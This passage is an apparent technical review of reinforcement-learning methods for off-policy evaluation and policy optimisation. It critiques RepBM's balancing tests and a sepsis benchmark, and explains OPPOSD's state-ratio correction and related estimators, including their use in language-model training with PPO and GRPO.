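Without $\mathrm{MSE}_\mu$, the term that Reviewer 2 questioned, the error rises from 0.41 to 41.8 on the long Cart Pole task and from 12.3 to 72.6 on Mountain Car. Hardly any trajectories match $\pi$ late in the task, so the transfer-learning argument can explain this increase, although the theory can't.

Liu and colleagues also varied the balance weight $\alpha$:

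| | Long task, average value | Long task, individual values | Short task, average value | Short task, individual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.754 | 1.313 | 0.125 | 0.551 |
| RepBM, $\alpha=0$ | 0.554 | 1.178 | 0.114 | 0.672 |
| $\alpha=0.01$ | 0.412 | 1.033 | 0.078 | 0.481 |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.406 | 1.008 | 0.114 | 0.702 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.389 | 1.023 | 0.357 | 1.684 |
| $\alpha=10$ | 2.287 | 3.903 | 0.365 | 1.545 |

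On the long task, RepBM beats the plain model at every setting of $\alpha$ up to 1. On the short task, RepBM estimates individual values, the quantity the bound was designed for, better than the plain model only at $\alpha=0.01$ and worse at the other four settings.

In the preprint, Liu and colleagues concluded that re-weighting the matching trajectories has more effect than the balance penalty. For Cart Pole, this is true only for the average value on the long task, where re-weighting lowers the error by 0.200 and adding the penalty lowers it by a further 0.142. In the other three columns, the penalty at $\alpha=0.01$ lowers the error more than re-weighting does. Re-weighting alone raises the error for individual values on the short task.

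Nobody could draw up this table in a real application, because it requires the true value of $\pi$. Held-out data can show how well a model predicts what happened under $\mu$, but the goal is to estimate the value of $\pi$. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) addresses the general problem of choosing among candidate estimators using only the recorded data.

### Why these tests barely probe balancing

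The design of the Cart Pole test has a consequence that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. Their behaviour policy is $\varepsilon$-greedy, meaning that it departs from $\pi$ only through random actions. With $k$ actions it agrees with $\pi$ with probability $q=1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/k$ in every state, which for Cart Pole is 0.9. Take the trajectories that have matched $\pi$ so far. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of states among those that also agree at step $t$ is

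$$p(s_t\mid\text{agrees})=p(s_t)\,\frac{P(\text{agrees}\mid s_t)}{P(\text{agrees})}=p(s_t)\,\frac{q}{q}=p(s_t).$$

The same calculation with $1-q$ gives $p(s_t)$ for those that disagree. The factual and counterfactual groups therefore have the same distribution of states, so the true IPM is zero for any encoding.

The measured IPM isn't zero, because the groups are finite samples. According to Lee and colleagues, who compared their own method with RepBM, Liu and colleagues used the dot product of two encodings as the kernel. The IPM is then just the distance between the two groups' mean encodings. For groups of $m$ and $n$ trajectories with the same distribution and a fixed encoding, its expected square is

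$$\Bigl(\frac1m+\frac1n\Bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert\phi(s)-\mathbb{E}[\phi(s)]\bigr\rVert^2.$$

At the first step, $m$ is about 922 and $n$ about 102. Training can't change these numbers, so it can lower the penalty only by making the encodings less spread out or by fitting accidents of the sample. On this reading, $\alpha$ acts mainly as a regulariser, something that keeps a model simple so that it doesn't overfit. That would explain why a little of it helps and a lot of it hurts, even with no imbalance to remove. (The linear layers could undo the shrinkage by scaling the encoding back up, so the strength of the effect depends on the details of training.)

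The Cart Pole test also cannot show whether the matching weights improve on importance weights, because the two are identical there. The same is true of Mountain Car, and of the HIV test if its behaviour policy was a randomised version of the same $\pi$.

A real test of balancing needs a behaviour policy that departs from $\pi$ more often in some states than in others, as a clinician would. Liu and colleagues included such a test in the preprint but removed it before publication.

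### The sepsis test

That test used the records of 9,983 intensive-care patients with sepsis from the MIMIC-III hospital database. The records contained 47 measurements every four hours, and a patient's state combined the last four sets, or 188 numbers. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was the change in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, so negative returns were good. Each trajectory had ten steps.

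The evaluation policy never gave vasopressors. Nobody had run that policy on these patients, so Liu and colleagues randomly picked half of those who had never received vasopressors and treated their average return as the policy's true value. They then estimated that value from the remaining patients. Over ten such splits, RepBM's error was 0.09 and the plain model's was 0.23. Importance sampling, which needed an estimate of the clinicians' policy, had an error of about 500,000.

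Reviewer 2 of Liu and colleagues' paper called this use of the data "very questionable". If doctors choose treatments according to a patient's condition, the split produces two different populations. Patients who never needed vasopressors were probably less ill, so their results are weak evidence of how the others would have fared without the drugs. The reviewer also pointed out that this is worse than a flaw in one algorithm, because a bad ground truth makes every algorithm's score unreliable. The reviewer leaned slightly towards rejection and would have preferred the paper without this section, but raised the score after Liu and colleagues promised revisions. The published paper uses the HIV simulator instead.

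Even if the ground truth were sound, the result would be weak. The average return was $-0.07$ without vasopressors and $-0.17$ with them. Liu and colleagues argued that only RepBM could confidently distinguish the two policies, because its error of 0.09 was smaller than the difference of 0.10. But an error of typical size would nearly erase that difference. Ignoring variation between the splits, guessing the treated group's average would have given an error of about 0.10, and always guessing zero an error of about 0.07. The plain model's error was larger than both.

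Balancing didn't help here. The error was 0.09 both without the penalty and at $\alpha=0.01$, then rose to 0.13 at 0.03 and 0.15 at 0.1. Liu and colleagues concluded that the improvement over the plain model came from re-weighting. The encoding may partly explain why balancing didn't help. It reduced a 188-dimensional state to 64 dimensions, so it could be invertible, as the theory requires, only if the patients' states varied in far fewer than 188 ways. But the ground truth is too doubtful to determine from this test whether balancing works on clinical data.

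RepBM's advantage over the plain model also depended on how they approximated the policies. The policy "never give vasopressors" doesn't specify the fluid dose, so they filled it in from the records of similar patients. With the 10 most similar patients, RepBM's error was 0.09. With 150, the number they needed to make importance sampling usable, its error was 0.14, compared with 0.19 for the plain model.

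### Long tasks and a successor

Lee and colleagues built their method, RepB-SDE, to avoid RepBM's shortage of matching data on long tasks. Instead of comparing two groups at every step, it compares all the recorded data with the states and actions that $\pi$ would produce over the long run. They discount later steps, so that step $t$ counts in proportion to $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Let $d^\pi$ be the resulting distribution and $D$ the data. Their bound on the error in the average value is

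$$\bigl|R^\pi-\hat R^\pi\bigr|\le\mathbb{E}_{D}[\text{model error}]+B_\phi\,\mathrm{IPM}\bigl(d^\pi_\phi,D_\phi\bigr),$$

where the subscript $\phi$ means that the comparison is between encodings.

The difficulty is that nobody has samples from $d^\pi$. Lee and colleagues get round it by replacing each function $g$ in the IPM with $\nu$, the expected discounted sum of $g$ along a trajectory of $\pi$. The gap between the two averages of $g$ then becomes

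$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]-\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\nu(s',a')\bigr],$$

where $a_0$ and $a'$ are actions that $\pi$ would choose. This requires only starting states and single recorded transitions. No trajectory has to match $\pi$, so the method uses all the data, and $\pi$ may be stochastic or have continuous actions.

Lee and colleagues compared RepB-SDE with RepBM on Cart Pole, the HIV simulator and Acrobot, in which a controller swings up a two-link pendulum. They used larger networks than Liu and colleagues and varied $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.9, with 200 repetitions. RepB-SDE had a lower error in individual values than RepBM in most cases. As $\varepsilon$ grew and the policies differed more, RepBM's advantage over a plain model hardly increased, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the data RepBM rejects. A calculation for Cart Pole supports this explanation.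 With $\varepsilon=0.9$, the policies agree 55% of the time, so after ten steps fewer than one of the 200 trajectories is expected to match.

However, their behaviour policy was also $\varepsilon$-greedy, so RepBM again had no true imbalance to correct. RepB-SDE did have one, because a random action changes which states come later, so the data differ from $d^\pi$. The comparison shows that RepB-SDE's penalty is useful in this setting, but it doesn't show how RepBM would perform where there is an imbalance for its own penalty to correct.

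Lee and colleagues also used RepB-SDE to improve policies on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. It scored higher than the same method without balancing on all 12 datasets. On one of the walking tasks, for example, it scored 72.1 against 56.3, where 100 is the score of a fully trained policy. Some of the differences were within the margin of error, and other methods did better on several datasets. These results are still better evidence for balancing than any of RepBM's own tests, although RepB-SDE uses a different penalty from RepBM.

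In *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022) moved the penalty from the model to the policy. They fit the model in the usual way and penalised the policy for visiting states and actions that are rare in the data. This suits policy improvement but not evaluation, where the policy is fixed.

Long horizons remain a problem for estimates based on fitted models. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) attributes this to small prediction errors that compound from step to step, and generates long trajectories by joining shorter ones. In *ADM-V2* (2026), Lin, Xiao and colleagues aim for models that stay accurate over the full horizon. RepBM's balance penalty doesn't address compounding errors directly, because it acts on the encoding of one state at a time.

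## Correcting policy gradients for the states visited

RepBM estimates the value of a policy that someone has already chosen. A hospital may also want to use the same records to search many candidate policies for a better one. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019) addresses this problem. Yao Liu and Emma Brunskill wrote it with Adith Swaminathan and Alekh Agarwal of Microsoft Research, and they called their algorithm OPPOSD, for Off-Policy Policy Optimization with State Distribution Correction.

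Liu, Brunskill and their colleagues did not build OPPOSD on RepBM, although they acknowledge that fitted models usually beat importance sampling at evaluation. A model like RepBM's is fitted to one evaluation policy, so a search that changes the policy thousands of times would need a new model each time. The models are also biased, and a search tends to pick policies whose value the model overstates. Finally, RepBM's bound covers only deterministic policies, whereas OPPOSD makes small changes to action probabilities.

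### The factor that Off-PAC omits

A policy gradient method starts with a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ that depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. It estimates the gradient of the expected return, which is the direction in which changing $\theta$ raises the return fastest. Then it takes a small step in that direction and repeats. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta R^\pi=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

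Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The update makes actions with high $Q^\pi$ more likely and weights each state by how often $\pi$ visits it. Both the return and the state distribution discount later steps by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. An actor-critic method learns the policy, called the actor, and an estimate of future returns, called the critic.

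In recorded data, the states and actions come from $\mu$. Two ratios correct for this:

$$\nabla_\theta R^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\mu}\Bigl[\underbrace{\frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^\mu(s)}}_{w(s),\ \text{omitted by Off-PAC}}\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\Bigr].$$

Off-PAC, which Degris, White and Sutton published in 2012, corrects for the actions but sets $w(s)=1$ everywhere. This avoids the high variance of multiplying action ratios along a whole trajectory. Many later algorithms, including DDPG and ACER, use the same gradient.

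Omitting $w$ does no harm if the policy can choose its action in each state separately, as in a table with one row per state. Improving the policy in one state then doesn't make it worse in another, so the weight given to each state doesn't matter. Degris, White and Sutton proved that their updates are correct in this tabular case. In a neural network, however, the states share parameters. An update that improves the policy in one state can make it worse in another, and the state weighting determines whether the update helps overall.

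### A case where Off-PAC never moves

Liu and colleagues constructed an example of this. From the starting state $s_0$, going left leads to $s_1$ and going right leads to $s_2$. The learned policy always goes left at $s_0$, so it only ever reaches $s_1$. In both $s_1$ and $s_2$ it must go left with the same probability $\alpha$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with RepBM's balance weight.)

| State | Return after going left | Return after going right | Gain from going left |
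|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| $s_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The policy's value is $\alpha\cdot1+(1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac12=(1+\alpha)/2$, so the best choice is $\alpha=1$. But the behaviour policy picks left and right equally often and visits $s_1$ and $s_2$ equally. Off-PAC's gradient is therefore

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\bigl(-\tfrac12\bigr)=0$$

for every $\alpha$. Even with a perfect critic, the policy never improves. If the behaviour policy had gone to $s_2$ 70% of the time, the gradient would be $-0.2$, and Off-PAC would push $\alpha$ to 0, the worst choice.

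The learned policy visits $s_1$ twice as often as the behaviour policy and never visits $s_2$, so $w(s_1)=2$ and $w(s_2)=0$. With these weights the gradient is $\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, which is the derivative of $(1+\alpha)/2$. The paper gives the gradient as $(1+\alpha)/4$, which can't be right for the stated values. A different normalisation of the state distribution could multiply the gradient by a constant, but couldn't make it depend on $\alpha$. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, since both expressions are positive and lead to $\alpha=1$.

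### Estimating the ratio from recorded transitions

Observing $d^\pi$ requires running $\pi$, so OPPOSD estimates $w$ with a method that Qiang Liu, Lihong Li, Ziyang Tang and Dengyong Zhou published in 2018 for policy evaluation. The method relies on a balance condition that equates how often $\pi$ visits a state with how often its trajectories start there or arrive from other states.

The weight $w(s)\rho(s,a)$, where $\rho(s,a)=\pi(a|s)/\mu(a|s)$, makes a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ count as often as it would under $\pi$. The average of this weight over all transitions into $s'$ must equal $w(s')$. In the example above, both policies start in $s_0$, so $w(s_0)=1$. The learned policy is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to go left there, so $w(s_1)=1\times2=2$. It never goes right, so $w(s_2)=0$.

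In general, define

$$L(w,f)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bigl(w(s)\rho(s,a)-w(s')\bigr)f(s')\bigr]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\bigl[(1-w(s_0))f(s_0)\bigr],$$

where the first average is over recorded transitions and the second is over starting states. If $\mu$ visits every state, $w$ is the true ratio exactly when $L(w,f)=0$ for every function $f$. The function $f$ serves to pick out the states where the balance fails. Training looks for the $w$ that makes the largest possible $L$ as small as possible. As with maximum mean discrepancy, using a kernel to limit $f$ gives the maximum a closed form.

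The ratio depends on the environment's dynamics. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) illustrates this with two MDPs that have the same rewards, critics and data distribution but different transition probabilities. Updates that use state ratios point in different directions in the two MDPs. OPPOSD doesn't require the transition probabilities, however, because the recorded next states provide the necessary information. Unlike RepBM, it does require $\mu(a|s)$, which appears in both $\rho$ and the gradient.

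### Actions that the data never show

The records need to cover the states and actions of at least one optimal policy. But during the search, the policy may choose an action in a state where no clinician ever took it, so the data can't show what would follow.

Liu and colleagues handle this by changing the MDP so that any action $\mu$ never takes in a state leads to a new absorbing state, where the reward is zero forever. This is the worst possible outcome because they assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every policy's value in the changed MDP is then at most its true value, and an optimal policy that the data cover keeps its full value. The search therefore can't gain from an action with unknown results. If rewards could be negative, the absorbing state might be better than continuing, so one would first have to shift the rewards.

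The method for estimating $w$ needs data from every state, including the absorbing one, so the algorithm generates artificial data for that state. With a small probability $\epsilon$, it replaces a recorded action with one that $\mu$ never takes and sends the rest of that trajectory to the absorbing state. These are the only dynamics known in advance, because Liu and colleagues defined them.

The construction requires discounting. If only the long-run average reward counted, any policy that might eventually reach the absorbing state would have a value of zero.

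### Training the actor and the critic

OPPOSD begins by training the actor to imitate the recorded actions, and it fits a critic and a ratio $w$ to this starting policy. If the imitation were perfect, $w$ would be 1 everywhere. Starting from the behaviour policy is useful when it already reaches some states with high rewards.

In the tests, each update of the actor followed 50 updates of $w$ and 10 of the critic. The critic estimates the value of each state. Its training target is the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and each sample is weighted by the action ratio. The gradient uses the same target in place of $Q^\pi$. Before each actor update, the program divides the weights $w$ by their average over the batch, so no weight can exceed the batch size.

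### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that OPPOSD approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, if the errors in $w$ and in the critic are small on average over the updates. More precisely, the average squared gradient is at most a term that shrinks with the number of updates plus a term proportional to the squared errors. The theorem assumes the errors are small and doesn't show that training makes them so. A stationary point also may not be a good policy.

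The error term is divided by the square of the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any action. On Cart Pole, where the behaviour policy chose between two actions at random, this multiplies the errors by 4. In the HIV test, the probability of each of the four actions could be as low as 0.075, which multiplies the errors by about 178.

The proof also omits sampling noise. It bounds the error of a gradient computed from a random sample using only the errors in $w$ and the critic, which implies that the gradient is exact whenever those two are. In the example with $s_1$ and $s_2$, a sample from $s_1$ gives a gradient of 1 and a sample from $s_2$ gives 0, while the true gradient is 1/2. The proof uses a constant step size, so this noise would keep disturbing the policy. Large batches reduce the noise, and with the tests' batch size of 5,000, the typical error in this example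 is about 0.007. The theorem holds if the gradient at each update is an exact average over the data distribution, or if the bound includes an extra term for the noise.

### Tests on Cart Pole and the HIV simulator

For Cart Pole, Liu and colleagues collected 500 trajectories by pushing the cart at random. The pole stayed up for an average of 22 steps out of a possible 200. They extended each trajectory to 200 steps by repeating the final state, so about 89% of the recorded states came after a fall. For a policy that never dropped the pole, the other 11% would need an average weight of about 9.

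In the HIV simulator, random treatment rarely reached a rewarding state, so they first trained a mediocre policy and then collected 1,000 trajectories with a mixture of 70% that policy and 30% random choices. Each trajectory had 200 steps of five days each.

Over 10 runs on each task, OPPOSD found substantially better policies than either Off-PAC or the behaviour policy. The comparison with Off-PAC is a fair test of the correction because both algorithms used the same critic training, the same warm start and several critic updates per actor update. In principle, the absorbing state did not contribute to the difference, because both behaviour policies gave every action a positive probability.

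OPPOSD also beat SAC and ACER, but these comparisons are less informative because both algorithms were designed to collect new data as they learn, and here they had to learn from a fixed dataset. SAC was also designed for continuous actions, so Liu and colleagues had to derive a version for discrete ones. They didn't compare OPPOSD with methods that learn only a value function, such as fitted Q-iteration, although they note that such methods are known to handle distribution mismatch better.

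On the HIV task they tried two simpler variants, one that estimated $w$ without discounting and one that discounted $w$ but not the sampling of states. Neither differed significantly from the full method. The test therefore supports correcting for the states visited, but doesn't show that the correction must follow the discounted theory exactly.

The last policy in a run was sometimes excellent and sometimes noticeably worse, so Liu and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to choose which policy to deploy. In five HIV runs, they saved a policy after every 1,000 actor updates and estimated its value with Qiang Liu's method on fresh data from the behaviour policy. The estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the true values on one evaluation dataset and 0.71 on another. The policy with the highest estimate had a true value well above Off-PAC's best result.

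### When state ratios reduce variance

The case for $w$ over a product of action ratios is that it should have lower variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, examined this for value estimates. The ratio for a state and action at step $t$ is the average of the products over all the histories that lead there:

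$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[\rho_{1:t}\,\big|\,s_t,a_t\bigr]=\frac{d^\pi_t(s_t,a_t)}{d^\mu_t(s_t,a_t)}.$$

Averaging removes noise from the weight at each step. But the return is a sum over steps, so its variance also depends on the covariances between weighted rewards at different steps, which averaging can increase. In one two-step example, the variance is 0.23 for ordinary importance sampling, 0.27 for the step-wise version and 0.32 with state ratios, even though the ratios are exact.

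With exact state ratios, the variance grows no faster than the square of the horizon $T$, rather than exponentially, provided that the state and action ratios are bounded and the state distributions are sufficiently smooth. Quadratic growth can still occur, for example when the first action leads to one of two separate chains of states, only one of which gives a reward of 1 per step. If the evaluation policy always enters the rewarding chain and the behaviour policy enters each half the time, a single trajectory gives an estimate of either $2T$ or 0, with a variance of $T^2$.

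These results assume that someone supplies the correct ratio. OPPOSD has to estimate it again as the policy changes, which adds its own error.

### Other ways to handle the mismatch

Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson developed another correction to Off-PAC in 2019. They define a new objective that can weight states by how often the behaviour policy visits them, how often the learned policy does, or something in between, and they derive its gradient. According to Liu and colleagues, their method requires the gradient of the state ratio, and therefore new data during training. OPPOSD keeps the ordinary objective and estimates its gradient from old data, which is simpler and works with a fixed dataset. Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson's convergence proof assumes a perfect ratio and critic, while Liu and colleagues' theorem allows for errors in both.

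Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, object that state corrections often don't scale to continuous-control tasks. OPPOSD was tested only on tasks with discrete actions and at most six state variables, so we can't tell from those tests whether it would scale. Islam and colleagues instead penalise the policy for moving away from the states in the data. They estimate which states the current policy visits from its most recent trajectories, so their method needs fresh data too. They also found that DDPG, a standard algorithm, did worse on a simulated running task the older its training data were. This fits the state-mismatch explanation, although old data differ in their actions as well.

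The need to know $\mu$ was easier to remove. In *DualDICE* (2019), Nachum and colleagues estimate the ratio for state-action pairs without knowing which policy or policies produced the data, and without using importance weights. *AlgaeDICE* (2019), also by Nachum and colleagues, extends this to policy gradients from arbitrary data. *GenDICE* (2020) generalises both DualDICE and Qiang Liu's method. Ratio estimators of this family are still in use. For example, *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) derives its correction from the same balance condition, applied to state-action pairs.

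### The same correction in language-model training

PPO and GRPO, two policy gradient methods common in language-model training, also omit the state ratio. They collect a batch of data with the current policy and reuse it for several updates, so the policy drifts from the one that produced the batch. They limit the resulting error by restricting how much each update can change the policy.

Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, points out that when a model writes text, the state ratio equals the product of the earlier action ratios. The state is everything written so far, so only one sequence of choices leads to it, leaving no other histories to average over. This product is easy to compute, but it has the exponential variance that OPPOSD was designed to avoid.

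As a compromise, Siboni raises the product to a power between 0 (PPO) and 1 (the full correction). In a small test where the gradients could be computed exactly, PPO's average update had a cosine of only 0.20 with the true gradient (1 means the same direction). A power of 0.25 raised the cosine to 0.53 and cut the mean squared error of the estimated improvement from 0.296 to 0.203. The full correction had no bias, but its mean squared error was 2.90. On hard scheduling tasks, applying the correction briefly at the start, while reusing each batch heavily, sped up learning, but applying it throughout either had no effect or did harm.

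In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same product for language models and find that training with it directly is unstable. They replace it with the geometric mean of the action ratios up to the current token, and tighten the limit on updates as the text gets longer. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 41.0 on four mathematics competitions, compared with 27.7 for GRPO and 40.5 for the best method without a state correction.

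The geometric mean removes most of the correction along with the variance. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the true ratio is about 21,000, but the geometric mean is 1.01. The gain over GRPO is therefore better evidence for the value of stable weights and well-chosen limits than for the value of correcting the state distribution.
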